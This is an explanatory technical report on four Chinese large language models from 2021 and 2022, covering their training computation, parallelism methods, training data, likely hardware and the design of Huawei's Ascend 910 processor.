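# Chinese Large Language Models of 2021 and 2022 and the Processors They Were Trained On

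## What is needed to train a language model with 200 billion parameters

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Training the network means finding good values for its adjustable numbers, called parameters. In May 2020 the American company OpenAI described GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). The paper's tests showed that GPT-3 could translate or answer questions from a handful of examples in its input, with no further training for the task. Outsiders could use GPT-3 only through OpenAI's programming interface, and its training text was mostly English. In *PanGu-α*, Zeng, Ren and colleagues (2021) gave these as their reasons for building a very large Chinese model.

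Chinese laboratories published several models with about 200 billion parameters or more in 2021. In April, Zeng's team from Huawei and Peng Cheng Laboratory presented PanGu-α, which has 207 billion parameters. *CPM-2* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2021), published in June, describes a model from Tsinghua University and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence in two versions, with 11 billion and 198 billion parameters. *Yuan 1.0* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2021), published in October, describes a 246-billion-parameter model from the server maker Inspur. *ERNIE 3.0 Titan* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2021), published in December, describes the largest of the four, a 260-billion-parameter model that the search company Baidu built with Peng Cheng Laboratory.

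### What happens in a training run

A language model processes text as tokens, which are often words or parts of words. In each training step, a batch of text passes through the network's layers, which predict each next token (the forward pass). The software compares these predictions with the actual tokens, then works back through the layers to calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter the error (the backward pass). An optimiser uses the results, called gradients, to adjust each parameter slightly. At GPT-3's full batch size of 3.2 million tokens, its 300 billion training tokens amount to about 94,000 steps.

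Most of the parameters are in matrices. A standard layer of width h has four h × h attention matrices, which relate the tokens to one another, and two feed-forward matrices, each four times as large, for a total of about 12h² parameters. PanGu-α has 64 layers of width 16,384, which gives 3.2 billion parameters per layer and 206 billion altogether, very close to the published total.

Nearly all the arithmetic is multiplication by these matrices, and accelerators are processors built for that work. Nvidia's GPUs are the best-known accelerators, and Huawei's Ascend 910 is another. Programmers write the model in a training framework such as PyTorch, Huawei's MindSpore or Baidu's PaddlePaddle. The chipmaker's software (CUDA for Nvidia, CANN for Huawei) turns the framework's operations into instructions for the chip.

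A run on many chips also needs a communication layer, a library such as Nvidia's NCCL that moves numbers between them. NCCL's most important operation here is the all-reduce, in which every chip contributes an array of numbers and receives the sum of all the arrays. The speed of an all-reduce depends on the links between chips, which are much faster within a server than between servers.

### How many operations training takes

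Training computation is counted in FLOP, single floating-point operations. For a model with N parameters and D training tokens, the usual estimate is

C ≈ 6 × N × D

The rule of six operations per weight per token appears in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), and *CWM* (2025) contains a short derivation. The forward pass takes two operations because the chip multiplies each weight by an input value and adds the product to a running sum. The backward pass takes four, two to compute the gradient for the weight and two to compute the gradient for the layer's input, which the layer below uses to compute its own gradients. *Truncate or Not?* (2026) still uses the same count.

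GPT-3, the reference point for a model of this size, has 174.6 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, training comes to 3.14 × 10²³ FLOP, or 3,640 petaFLOP/s-days. A petaFLOP/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second sustained for one day.

The estimate leaves out the part of attention that compares tokens with one another, which is small for very wide models. By the formula in *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues, 2021), including it would add about 1% for PanGu-α, whose training sequences were 1,024 tokens long. The error is larger if N includes parameters that are not used for a given token. PanGu-α, Yuan 1.0 and ERNIE 3.0 Titan are dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. The 198-billion-parameter CPM-2 is a mixture-of-experts model.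 Its feed-forward layers each contain many parallel sub-networks, and each token passes through only one per layer. It therefore needs the memory of a 198-billion-parameter model but roughly the same computation per token as the 11-billion-parameter CPM-2. CPM-2 also has separate halves for reading and writing. For T5, a Google model with the same design, the GPT-3 paper counts only half the parameters as active on any token, which gives three operations per parameter instead of the six for a dense GPT.

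Many large training runs compute the forward pass twice to save memory. The second pass adds two operations per parameter per token, which raises the total from 6 × N × D to 8 × N × D. A model with 207 billion parameters then needs 1.66 trillion operations per token instead of 1.24 trillion.

The Nvidia V100, on which OpenAI trained GPT-3, and its successor, the A100, are the standard of comparison for processors of this period. The figures for both chips come from Nvidia's datasheets for the V100 (2019) and the A100.

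| | V100 (SXM2 version) | A100 (40 GB version) |
|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers | 125 TFLOP/s | 312 TFLOP/s |
| Memory | 32 GB (also sold with 16 GB) | 40 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 900 GB/s | 1,555 GB/s |
| Link to other chips in the server | 300 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 300 W | 400 W |

One TFLOP/s is a trillion operations per second. At peak speed, a single V100 would take about 80 years to perform the 3.14 × 10²³ operations needed to train GPT-3. Narayanan and colleagues estimate that it would actually take 288 years, because no chip sustains its peak speed.

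### Why the model does not fit on one chip

A laboratory would need many chips just to finish training in a reasonable time, but memory is the harder constraint. In *ZeRO*, Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues (2019) worked out what a chip must hold in memory when training uses Adam, the most common optimiser, in mixed precision. In mixed precision, the forward and backward passes use 16-bit numbers, which take two bytes each, while the optimiser uses more precise 32-bit numbers, which take four. Adam also stores two running averages for every parameter, one of its gradient (momentum) and one of the gradient's square (variance).

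| Contents of memory | Bytes per parameter | For 207 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, 16-bit | 2 | 414 GB |
| Gradients, 16-bit | 2 | 414 GB |
| Exact copy of the weights, 32-bit | 4 | 828 GB |
| Momentum, 32-bit | 4 | 828 GB |
| Variance, 32-bit | 4 | 828 GB |
| Total | 16 | 3,312 GB |

At 16 bytes per parameter, a model of PanGu-α's size takes up about 3.3 terabytes before it processes any data. That alone would fill 104 chips with 32 GB of memory each, or 83 chips with 40 GB. Zeng and colleagues give about 750 GB for storing the parameters alone, which fits four bytes per parameter better than two, and compare this with the 30 to 40 GB of memory on the processors then on the market. *Scaling Large Language Model Training on Frontier with Low-Bandwidth Partitioning* (2025) still uses the 16-byte rule for a much newer machine.

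Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass that the backward pass uses again. *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models* (Korthikanti, Casper et al., 2022) derives a formula for their size in a standard transformer layer. With PanGu-α's dimensions, the formula gives 1.2 GB per layer, or about 80 GB over 64 layers, for one sequence of 1,024 tokens, and a batch contains many sequences.

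### Dividing the work

Engineers combine several ways of spreading a model over chips, because each of them relieves one shortage and creates some other cost.

Data parallelism is the simplest method. Several copies of the model each process a share of the batch, and an all-reduce combines their gradients so that every copy makes the same update. This speeds up training but doesn't reduce the memory each copy needs. Rajbhandari and colleagues found that plain data parallelism ran out of memory above 1.4 billion parameters on chips with 32 GB. The batch size also limits the number of copies, since a batch of 1,536 sequences can occupy at most 1,536 copies.

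Optimiser sharding removes the duplicate optimiser state that data parallelism creates. Each copy of the model stores and updates only its own slice of the Adam state, and the copies then exchange the new weights. With many copies, this reduces memory use from 16 bytes per parameter towards 4. Zhang and colleagues used it for CPM-2. ZeRO, developed by Rajbhandari and colleagues, can also shard the gradients, which reduces memory use to nearly 2 bytes per parameter, and then the weights, which increases communication by 50%. Unless the weights are sharded, 207 billion parameters still take up more than 414 GB per copy, so the model itself has to be split across processors.

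Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a layer. In *Megatron-LM* (2019), each chip holds some columns of the first feed-forward matrix and the matching rows of the second, computes its part independently, and adds its result to the others' in an all-reduce. Each layer needs two all-reduces in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. These are tolerable within a server but slow training severely when they run between servers. When Rajbhandari and colleagues ran a 40-billion-parameter model this way across two servers, each V100 reached about 5 TFLOP/s, less than 5% of its peak.

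Pipeline parallelism places successive groups of layers on different chips, usually in different servers, and the chips send each other only the output at the boundary between two groups. The last chips are idle while the pipeline fills, and the first ones are idle while it empties. If there are p stages and the batch goes through in m small portions, the idle time equals (p − 1)/m of the useful computing time, so a long pipeline needs a large batch to limit the idle time.

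Recomputation reduces the memory needed for activations. The chip stores only the input of each layer and runs the layer forward again when the backward pass reaches it. For the PanGu-α sequence above, that cuts the stored activations from 80 GB to a little over 2 GB, plus working space for the layer in progress. This is the repeated forward pass in the 8 × N × D rule. It adds a third to the operations, and Korthikanti and colleagues measured 30 to 40% more running time. But recomputation also makes room for larger batches, and in a test by Narayanan and colleagues with a 145-billion-parameter model, throughput rose to as much as twice the best figure without it.

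To train Yuan 1.0, Wu and colleagues split each layer over 8 GPUs and the 76 layers over 38 pipeline stages, so one copy of the model occupied 304 GPUs. They ran seven copies in parallel, using 2,128 GPUs in total. At 16 bytes per parameter, each GPU held about 13 GB of weights, gradients and optimiser state, which left room for activations. Each copy processed its share of a batch in 480 portions, and by the formula above the pipeline's idle time was just under 8%.

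Full sharding alone can also fit a model of any size if there are enough chips, but in one test its speed per chip fell sharply as chips were added. Narayanan and colleagues compared it with their own combination of tensor, pipeline and data parallelism on a model of GPT-3's size with a fixed batch. On 384 A100s the two were close, with sharding reaching 144 TFLOP/s per chip and the combination 153. On 1,536 chips the combination still reached 141, while sharding fell to 44 because so much data had to cross between servers. This drop explains why a fast network matters about as much as fast chips. The comparison comes largely from Nvidia staff testing Nvidia's software, and they note that sharding can also be used with tensor parallelism.

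### Utilisation

Utilisation is the share of theoretical peak speed that a training run achieves, and it can be used to make a rough forecast of training time. Narayanan and colleagues divide 8 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens, by the number of chips times the speed each one sustains. For GPT-3 on 1,024 A100s at 140 TFLOP/s each, this gives 34 days.

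Those 140 TFLOP/s are 45% of the A100's peak, but a quarter of the operations only repeat the forward pass. Utilisation is about 34% by the 6 × N × D rule, which excludes these repeated operations. Authors use both counts and do not always state which, so percentages from different papers can differ by a third for the same performance. Korthikanti and colleagues, who also exclude the repeated operations, reached 42.1% with full recomputation for a 530-billion-parameter model on 2,240 A100s, and 54.2% after finding ways to avoid most of the recomputation.

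Wu and colleagues report 45% of theoretical peak for Yuan 1.0. They recomputed activations, and their formulas for computing time include the repeated forward pass, so the 45% probably includes it too. If so, the stricter figure, which excludes that pass, would again be about 34%.

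## Which processors, software and text each model was trained on

Two of the four teams named the chips they used. The other two said only that they used "GPUs", so their manufacturer has to be inferred.

| Model | Processors | Training framework | Training text | Evidence for the processors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PanGu-α | 2,048 Huawei Ascend 910, later 1,024 | MindSpore | 1.1 TB, Chinese | Direct statement by Zeng and colleagues |
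| ERNIE 3.0 Titan | Nvidia V100 at Baidu, Huawei Ascend 910 at Peng Cheng Laboratory | PaddlePaddle | 4 TB, Chinese | Direct statement by Sun and colleagues, without the share of each |
| Yuan 1.0 | 2,128 GPUs, maker unnamed | Unnamed | 5 TB, Chinese | Number stated by Wu and colleagues; Nvidia by inference |
| CPM-2 | GPUs from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), maker and number unnamed | Unnamed | 2.3 TB Chinese, 300 GB English | Supplier stated by Zhang and colleagues; Nvidia by inference |

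Zeng and colleagues trained PanGu-α on Huawei's Ascend processors and used Huawei software at every level. They wrote the model in MindSpore, ran it on the processors through CANN, and scheduled the jobs with ModelArts, Huawei's cloud platform. They began with 2,048 processors and moved to 1,024 partway through because they wanted the rest for other experiments.

Sun and colleagues report that ERNIE 3.0 Titan was trained with PaddlePaddle on Baidu's V100s and Peng Cheng Laboratory's Ascend 910s, so it counts as a mixed-hardware model. The largest Ascend configuration they describe has 1,920 processors. They don't give the number of V100s or the share of the training done at each site, so Huawei's share can't be calculated from the published figures.

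### CPM-2

Zhang and colleagues wanted to reduce the computation for training large models, the storage for a separate copy of the model for every task, and the number of GPUs needed to run the trained model.

The team trained the 11-billion-parameter dense model by removing 15% of the input text, in spans averaging ten tokens, and having the decoder predict the missing spans.

The mixture-of-experts version keeps the same width and number of layers but has 32 feed-forward sub-networks, or experts, wherever the dense model has one. The published totals are enough to work out where the parameters are. If F is the number of feed-forward parameters in the dense model and R is everything else, then

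R + F = 11 billion
R + 32F = 198 billion

which makes F about 6 billion and R about 5 billion. The 31 experts per layer that any one token skips account for some 187 billion parameters.

Training went through three stages, and each stage started from the weights of the previous one. The team calls this knowledge inheritance.

The team trained the model only on Chinese text in the Chinese stage and added English in the bilingual stage. The new English tokens had no embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, so the team started each one with the embedding of a shorter token that forms its beginning, or of a random token if there was none. Training on English could also make the model lose its ability in Chinese, but a mix of one part English to two parts Chinese prevented this in the team's experiments.

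In the mixture-of-experts stage, the team created the experts by copying the bilingual model. A gate sent each token to one expert. The gate was a random projection, kept fixed during training, that tends to send similar tokens to the same expert. The copies diverged because each received different tokens.

This order is attractive because most of the learning happens in a small model. How much it saved is unclear, since the team published no training times, token counts or comparison with a run from scratch.

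After fine-tuning, the dense model scored 198 on the Chinese benchmark CUGE, against 190 for Google's 13-billion-parameter mT5-XXL, on a scale where the smallest mT5 scores 100. The team published no such scores for the 198-billion-parameter version.

Fine-tuning adjusts all 11 billion parameters for each task. The team also tried prompt tuning, which keeps those parameters fixed and trains 100 extra vectors placed in the input. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, for a total of 409,600, or 0.0037% of the model's size. On eight tasks, prompt tuning reduced the share of GPU memory in use by 22 to 50 percentage points. Scores stayed within about two points of fine-tuning on seven tasks but were five to six points lower on the eighth, which involved ranking search results. Prompt tuning took longer overall because it needed many more steps.

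The 198-billion-parameter model was harder to run because its weights take up 396 GB at two bytes each, about ten times the memory of a 40 GB A100. The team used a program called InfMoE, which keeps the experts in the server's ordinary memory and copies them to a single GPU as needed. InfMoE loads the next expert while the GPU computes with the current one.

This works only if the experts come in a suitable order. All experts are the same size, so each takes the same time β to load. The computing time α differs, because some experts receive more tokens than others. A run of experts with little to do would leave the GPU waiting for the next load. InfMoE therefore looks for an order in which, for every position t,

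(t − 1)β ≤ α₁ + … + αₜ₋₁ ≤ (t + K − 1)β

where K is the number of experts that fit on the GPU. The lower limit ensures that expert t has arrived by the time the GPU is ready for it. The upper limit stops experts from arriving faster than the GPU can use them and filling its memory. In some cases no order meets both conditions, for instance when the batch is so small that there is too little computing to cover the loading.

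InfMoE is also the best evidence of the hardware. The team built it on TensorRT, Nvidia's software for running finished models, and used CUDA streams, which are queues of work that an Nvidia GPU can process at the same time. Both require Nvidia chips, so the team ran CPM-2 on an Nvidia GPU, but this doesn't prove they trained it on one.

The training set-up is also consistent with Nvidia GPUs, but it isn't enough to identify the chip. The team divided each copy of the model among four GPUs. The weights and gradients of 11 billion parameters take about 44 GB, or 11 GB per GPU. With sharded optimiser state, each GPU also holds only a slice of the Adam state. All of this would fit on a 32 GB V100 or a 40 GB A100.

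CPM-2 almost certainly used Nvidia GPUs, and V100s are the more likely guess. Related projects offer some further support for this. *Recent Trends in China's Large Language Model Landscape* (Ding and Xiao, 2023) lists the hardware of 26 Chinese models, including three others from Tsinghua and BAAI in 2020 and 2021 that all used V100s: the first CPM (64 chips), GLM (64) and the image generator CogView (512).

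### Yuan 1.0

Yuan 1.0's cluster layout is much better documented than its chips. According to Inspur's technical white paper on the model, *“源1.0”大模型技术白皮书* (2022), each pipeline stage was a single server whose eight GPUs together held two of the 76 layers.

Wu and colleagues chose the model's dimensions to suit this arrangement. Their guide was the ratio of arithmetic to communication, since a chip that waits for data is wasted. For tensor parallelism, they put the ratio at

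96t / 8(t − 1) × (h + S/6)

where t is the number of GPUs sharing a layer, h is the width of the layer and S is the length of the training sequences in tokens. The number of layers does not appear in the formula, so a wider model gains and a deeper one does not. GPT-3 has 96 layers of width 12,288, while Yuan 1.0 has 76 of width 16,384. With sequences of 2,048 tokens on eight GPUs, Yuan's extra width means about a third more arithmetic for every number exchanged.

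Depth also increases idle time in the pipeline. With Yuan's 38 stages, idle time was 7.7% of useful computing time (37/480). GPT-3's 96 layers, placed two to a server, would have needed 48 stages and raised it to 9.8%.

A larger batch would reduce the idle time further, but very large batches can make training unstable, so the team set a ceiling of 10 million tokens and used a batch of 3,360 sequences, or 6.9 million tokens. Longer sequences improve the ratio for all three kinds of parallelism, but the memory needed for attention grows with the square of the sequence length. Recomputation allowed the team to fit sequences of 2,048 tokens in memory.

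To choose a design for Yuan, the team first trained two 13-billion-parameter models on 1,792 GPUs, with 300 billion tokens each. One was an ordinary language model, in which every token depends only on those before it. The other was a prefix language model, which can read the given part of a text in both directions. The prefix model did better after fine-tuning, averaging 72.7 against 69.1 on a set of Chinese tasks. Without fine-tuning, the ordinary model was slightly ahead, at 56.9 against 55.8. The team chose the ordinary design because it judged fine-tuning uneconomical for a model of 245 billion parameters.

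Neither the research paper nor the white paper's chapter on training names the GPU. In that chapter, Inspur credits Nvidia's Megatron-LM for the method of splitting layers and uses the A100 as its unit of comparison, putting GPT-3's training at a year on 64 of them. An overview of a cluster toolkit from Inspur (2023) lists Nvidia GPUs from the A100 to the H100, along with CUDA and NCCL, but it dates from two years later and is better evidence of what the company generally used than of what was in this cluster.

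Yuan 1.0's training time could identify the chip it was trained on. The model has 245.7 billion parameters (N) and processed 180 billion tokens (D), which takes 3.54 × 10²³ operations by the 8 × N × D rule. At the reported 45% of peak speed, the time needed for those operations depends on the chip.

| If the GPUs were | Speed per GPU at 45% of peak | Training time on 2,128 GPUs |
|---|---|---|
| V100 | 56 TFLOP/s | 34 days |
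| A100 | 140 TFLOP/s | 14 days |

If the 45% excludes the repeated forward pass, the times drop by a quarter, to 26 and 10 days. A published duration would therefore settle the question, but Wu and colleagues don't give one, and Ding and Xiao list both the manufacturer and the time as unspecified.

The speed is weak evidence for the A100. Narayanan and colleagues used the same 140 TFLOP/s per A100 in their forecast for GPT-3, with the same three-way division of the work. But 45% was also plausible for a V100, since Sun and colleagues assumed 50% in their own estimate. Nvidia almost certainly made the processors, but the A100 is only the better guess.

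### Where the text came from

Chinese text was scarce as well. GPT-3's training text was about 93% English by word count. In early 2021 Zeng and colleagues knew of only three Chinese collections of 100 GB or more, the largest with about 300 GB available. Zeng's group and the Yuan team each built their own collection, mainly from Common Crawl, a public web archive run by an American non-profit.

| Source | PanGu-α | Yuan 1.0 |
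|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 715 GB | 4,200 GB |
| Books | 299 GB | 655 GB |
| News | 36 GB | Within public datasets |
| Public datasets | 28 GB | 268 GB |
| Encyclopaedias | 22 GB | 10.5 GB |

Common Crawl, an American archive, supplied about 65% of the text for PanGu-α and 82% for Yuan 1.0, so a model trained with Chinese processors and software could still draw most of its text from a foreign archive.

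Wu and colleagues started with 866,304 GB of data from Common Crawl. Selecting Chinese articles left 12,200 GB, and later filters left 4,200 GB, about 0.5% of the original. Both teams discarded pages with less than 60% Chinese characters and converted traditional characters to simplified ones.

Both teams also used lists of sensitive words to filter their text. The PanGu-α team collected 724 words and removed any document containing more than three of them. The Yuan team had 9,759 words in two classes. It removed any article containing a word from the stricter class, but only the paragraph where a word from the milder class appeared.

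The two teams trained classifiers to filter out advertising and junk. Inspur's classifier for Yuan removed about 2 TB, half of it advertisements. To find training examples, Inspur looked for sentences to which an existing language model assigned low probability, long passages with few keywords, and clusters of near-identical sentences, which are typical of adverts and website notices. Reviewers then checked samples of the rejected advertisements and judged about 1.6% to be good text.

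A model may train on only part of its corpus. Inspur had 5 TB of text available for Yuan, but the model processed 180 billion tokens, or roughly a seventh of that text. This estimate is based on PanGu-α, whose roughly 1 TB training set contains 258.5 billion tokens, or about four bytes per token. At that rate, 5 TB would hold some 1.26 trillion tokens. The estimate is approximate because the two models split text into tokens differently.

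Teams also changed the proportions of text from different sources. Encyclopaedias made up 2% of PanGu-α's text by size, but Zeng and colleagues gave them 6.9% of the training mix because of their quality.

ERNIE 3.0 Titan used the 4 TB corpus of its predecessor, ERNIE 3.0, which covers 11 categories of text. Sun and colleagues added two collections. The first pairs 2 million natural paragraphs with versions that ERNIE 3.0 generated from their opening sentences, and Titan was trained to tell the two apart. The second contains texts labeled by genre, topic, keywords, sentiment and length, so that users could later ask for text with those properties.

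CPM-2 was trained on WuDaoCorpus, a collection of encyclopaedias, novels, questions and answers, scientific literature, news and reviews. Zhang and colleagues found that the standard software for splitting text into tokens inserted many redundant space tokens into Chinese, which is written without spaces, and made the sequences much longer. They replaced it with a simpler method. The computation needed for training is proportional to the number of tokens, so this reduced it on any hardware.

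### How many Chinese models avoided Nvidia

Ding and Xiao's survey, which the Centre for the Governance of AI published in April 2023, covers a wider set of 26 models from 2020 to 2022. They chose the models mainly for their size and training computation. Some generate images or combine text with pictures and sound.

Ding and Xiao write that only three of the 26 models are explicitly described as trained without Nvidia GPUs. Their examples are PanGu-α, ERNIE 3.0 Titan and BaGuaLu, a mixture-of-experts model that its developers ran on a Chinese Sunway supercomputer. Titan doesn't belong in this group, because Baidu's part of the training used Nvidia V100s. The survey's own table lists both an Nvidia and a non-Nvidia chip for Titan.

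The same table contains a model that the count leaves out. Zidong Taichu, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences released in September 2021, has 100 billion parameters and handles images, text and sound. Its hardware entry is "Huawei Ascend", with no number of chips and no duration. A recount of the whole table gives this:

| Hardware named in the table | Number of models | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia only | 15 | Eight on V100s, seven on A100s |
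| Nvidia and Ascend | 1 | ERNIE 3.0 Titan |
| Ascend only | 2 | PanGu-α, Zidong Taichu |
| Sunway supercomputer only | 1 | BaGuaLu |
| No chip named | 7 | Yuan 1.0, CPM-2 and five others |

The number of models trained without Nvidia chips is still three, but only because the two errors cancel out. Three is a minimum, since seven models have no chip named. Of those seven, Yuan 1.0, CPM-2 and Alibaba's PLUG were probably trained on Nvidia chips. Ding and Xiao report in their text a plan to use 128 A100s for PLUG.

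Ding and Xiao wrongly say Baidu's researchers estimated that training Titan would take 28 days on 2,048 V100s. Sun and colleagues made that estimate for a model like GPT-3, to show how demanding such training is. It gives no information about the cluster that Baidu used for Titan.

The four models trained wholly or partly on Chinese-designed processors all have at least 100 billion parameters. Only ten models in the table are that large. The other 16 are smaller or have no stated size, and every chip named for them is Nvidia's.

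The developers' state backing is a simpler explanation for the use of domestic processors in very large models than any special advantage of the processors. Peng Cheng Laboratory, a government-sponsored institute in Shenzhen, took part in both PanGu-α and Titan. Zidong Taichu came from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and BaGuaLu ran at a national supercomputing centre. State-backed institutions had large domestic machines and a reason to show what those machines could do. A university group with a smaller model and a free choice of hardware seems to have chosen Nvidia.

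### Domestic hardware as advertising

That reason was partly national pride. Ding and Xiao use "technonationalism" to mean treating a technical achievement as a measure of the country's strength. They find it in the preference for Chinese chips and software, in worries about losing access to Western models, and in boasts about beating those models. They observe that companies used it to promote their brands and products.

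Titan is an example of how this presentation can distort the record. In their passage on domestic technology, Ding and Xiao say Baidu's researchers stressed PaddlePaddle and Huawei's Ascend chips, but do not mention the V100s. Sun and colleagues list the V100s and the Ascends together in their technical account. The abstract mentions PaddlePaddle but no chips.

The claim of domestic technology is much better founded for PanGu-α. Ding and Xiao quote Huawei's researchers on the "domestic full-stack software and hardware ecosystem" behind the model, and the chip, CANN, MindSpore and ModelArts were all Huawei's. "Domestic" here refers to who designed the processor, not where it was made. In their abstract and conclusion, Zeng and colleagues name MindSpore and the 2,048 Ascend processors without mentioning their origin.

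BAAI publicized CPM-2, CogView and other models together under the name WuDao 2.0 in the summer of 2021. English-language reports described WuDao 2.0 as a single model with 1.75 trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-3. Ding and Xiao point out that it was a series of separate models and that no paper clearly describes one of that size.

OpenAI did not offer GPT-3 in China, and a BAAI expert warned in an official video that such restrictions could become a "technological blockade" if language models turned into a strategic resource. The expert was talking about access to finished models, not the chips used to train them. By the survey's count, most of the Chinese models whose developers named their hardware were trained on chips from an American company.

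## The Ascend 910 processor and the Peng Cheng cluster

The main Chinese-designed alternative to those American chips was the Ascend 910, which Huawei launched with MindSpore on 23 August 2019. At launch, Huawei (2019) called it the world's most powerful AI processor. That was a fair claim based on specifications, since the chip's peak speed with 16-bit numbers was about twice the V100's and Nvidia had not yet announced the A100.

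Huawei reused the name "Ascend 910" for later chips, which can cause confusion. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counted five versions of the 2019 chip, including a "910 A" and a "910 B", while "910B" without the space is a second-generation chip from 2022. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (2025) uses "Ascend 910", with no suffix, for a 2024 chip with two compute dies. Only the first generation existed when the PanGu-α and Titan teams trained their models.

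### The Da Vinci core

The Ascend 910 combines several pieces of silicon, called dies, in one package. The largest holds 32 identical Da Vinci cores, a second handles input and output, and four stacks of high-bandwidth memory are beside them. Huawei's engineers presented the design at the 2019 Hot Chips conference in slides titled *DaVinci* (Liao, Tu and colleagues, 2019).

Each core has three computing units. The matrix unit, which Huawei calls the cube, multiplies two 16 × 16 matrices of 16-bit numbers in a single clock cycle, using 4,096 multiplications and 4,096 additions. With 32 cores running at 1 GHz, the chip performs 262 trillion operations per second, which Huawei gives as 256 TFLOP/s, or 8 TFLOP/s per core. The vector unit processes 128 16-bit numbers at a time and handles work other than matrix multiplication, such as activation functions and normalisation. The scalar unit is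 a small general-purpose processor that runs the program's loops, calculates addresses and sends instructions to the other units.

A cube has the advantage of doing a lot of arithmetic with each number it reads. Two 16 × 16 matrices contain 512 numbers, and the cube uses each one 16 times. In Liao's comparison, which adjusts both designs to the same manufacturing process, a Da Vinci core delivers 8 TFLOP/s from 13.2 mm² of silicon, and a GPU core with a matrix unit delivers 1.7 TFLOP/s from 5.2 mm². The Da Vinci core therefore delivers almost twice as much per square millimetre, though the comparison is Huawei's own.

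The vector unit performs only 256 operations per cycle, compared with the cube's 8,192. A transformer uses the vector unit in every layer, and the cube may sit idle until it finishes. CSET thinks this is probably why Huawei gave each core a second vector unit in the next generation.

The data passes through several levels of memory on its way to these units.

| Memory | Size | Use |
|---|---|---|
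| L0A and L0B | 64 KB each per core | The two blocks that the cube is about to multiply |
| L0C | 256 KB per core | Running sums of the products |
| Unified buffer | 256 KB per core | Inputs and outputs of the vector unit |
| L1 | 1 MB per core | Blocks that the core will use again |
| L2 | 32 MB for the whole chip | Data on its way to or from any core |
| High-bandwidth memory | 32 GB for the whole chip | Weights, gradients, optimiser state and activations |

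The cores' buffers and the shared L2 add up to 84 MB, the total that the chip analysis firm TechInsights gives.

### One matrix multiplication, step by step

One of the attention matrices in PanGu-α is 16,384 by 16,384. Multiplying it by the activations for one sequence of 1,024 tokens takes 550 billion operations, or 2.1 milliseconds at the Ascend 910's peak speed. In actual training, several chips share such a matrix, but the steps on each chip are the same.

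1. The host computer sends the compiled program to a scheduler on the chip, which gives each core a part of the result to calculate.
2. In each core, a transfer engine copies blocks of activations and weights from high-bandwidth memory into L1. L2 keeps a copy in case another core needs the same block.
3. A second transfer engine copies a smaller block, or tile, of activations from L1 into L0A and a tile of weights into L0B.
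4. The cube multiplies the tiles, one pair of 16 × 16 pieces per cycle, and adds the products to the running sums in L0C.
5. Once a tile of the result is complete, the core moves it to the unified buffer, where the vector unit can apply an activation function. A transfer engine then writes the tile to high-bandwidth memory.

Keeping the cube supplied with data is difficult. The cube takes 512 cycles, or 0.51 microseconds, to multiply two tiles of 128 × 128 numbers. The two tiles take up 64 KB, and a core can read 128 GB/s from the rest of the chip, so fetching them also takes 0.51 microseconds. A core that fetched two new tiles for every multiplication would have no time to spare, even if all the tiles were already in L2. The high-bandwidth memory supplies only 1.2 TB/s to all 32 cores together, or 37.5 GB/s each. At that rate the fetch would take 1.75 microseconds, more than three times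 as long as the multiplication.

Programs for the chip therefore have to use each tile many times before replacing it. *SGEMM-cube* (Xue, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a program developed at Peng Cheng Laboratory that does this. The program keeps blocks of one matrix in L1 and passes the other matrix through in pieces, which roughly halves the traffic into the core. It also loads the next piece into a second buffer while the cube works on the current one, so each round takes about as long as the slower of loading and computing, instead of the sum of the two.

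Software has to order every data transfer in a Da Vinci core, whereas hardware caches in Nvidia's GPUs do part of this work automatically. According to Huawei's programming manual, *Basic Architecture*, the scalar unit places instructions for the cube, the vector unit and the transfer engines in separate queues, which run in parallel. The program uses flags to synchronize the queues. For instance, the cube's queue waits until the transfer engine sets a flag to show that a load has finished. Xue and colleagues consider this software control the main reason programs tuned for GPUs run poorly on the Ascend 910.

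A good program can still get most of the speed out of the chip. Xue's group wanted 32-bit accuracy, which the cube doesn't offer, so they built each 32-bit multiplication out of three 16-bit ones. They reached 65.3 TFLOP/s, so the cubes were doing 196 TFLOP/s of 16-bit work, or 77% of their peak. A training run also spends time on vector operations and communication, so its utilisation will be lower than this figure for matrix multiplication alone. The lack of 32-bit matrix arithmetic matters little for mixed-precision training, because the optimiser updates each parameter separately and the vector unit can handle 32-bit numbers.

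### The chip against the V100 and A100

| | Ascend 910 | V100 | A100 (40 GB) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak speed with 16-bit numbers | 256 TFLOP/s | 125 TFLOP/s | 312 TFLOP/s |
| Memory | 32 GB | 32 GB | 40 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | 1,228 GB/s | 900 GB/s | 1,555 GB/s |
| Peak operations per byte of bandwidth | 208 | 139 | 201 |
| Links to other chips in the server | 90 GB/s | 300 GB/s | 600 GB/s |
| Maximum power | 310 W | 300 W | 400 W |
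| Peak speed per watt | 0.83 TFLOP/s | 0.42 TFLOP/s | 0.78 TFLOP/s |

The fourth row shows how many operations a program must perform on each byte from memory to keep the chip busy. The first A100 needed almost as many as the Ascend 910. Xue and colleagues give a lower figure for the A100, 153, and conclude that the Ascend 910 needs about 1.4 times as many, because they used the 2.04 TB/s memory bandwidth of the later 80 GB version. The multiplication in the example above performs more than 900 operations per byte if the chip reads each matrix only once, so large language models can in principle keep either chip busy.

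The links between chips are the Ascend 910's clearest weakness. Each chip has three 30 GB/s ports, enough to link four chips directly to one another, but a server holds eight. Nvidia's bandwidth figures include traffic in both directions, and even if Huawei's cover only one, the V100 has about 1.7 times the Ascend 910's bandwidth and the A100 more than three times. This weakness matters most for tensor parallelism, which requires frequent all-reduces.

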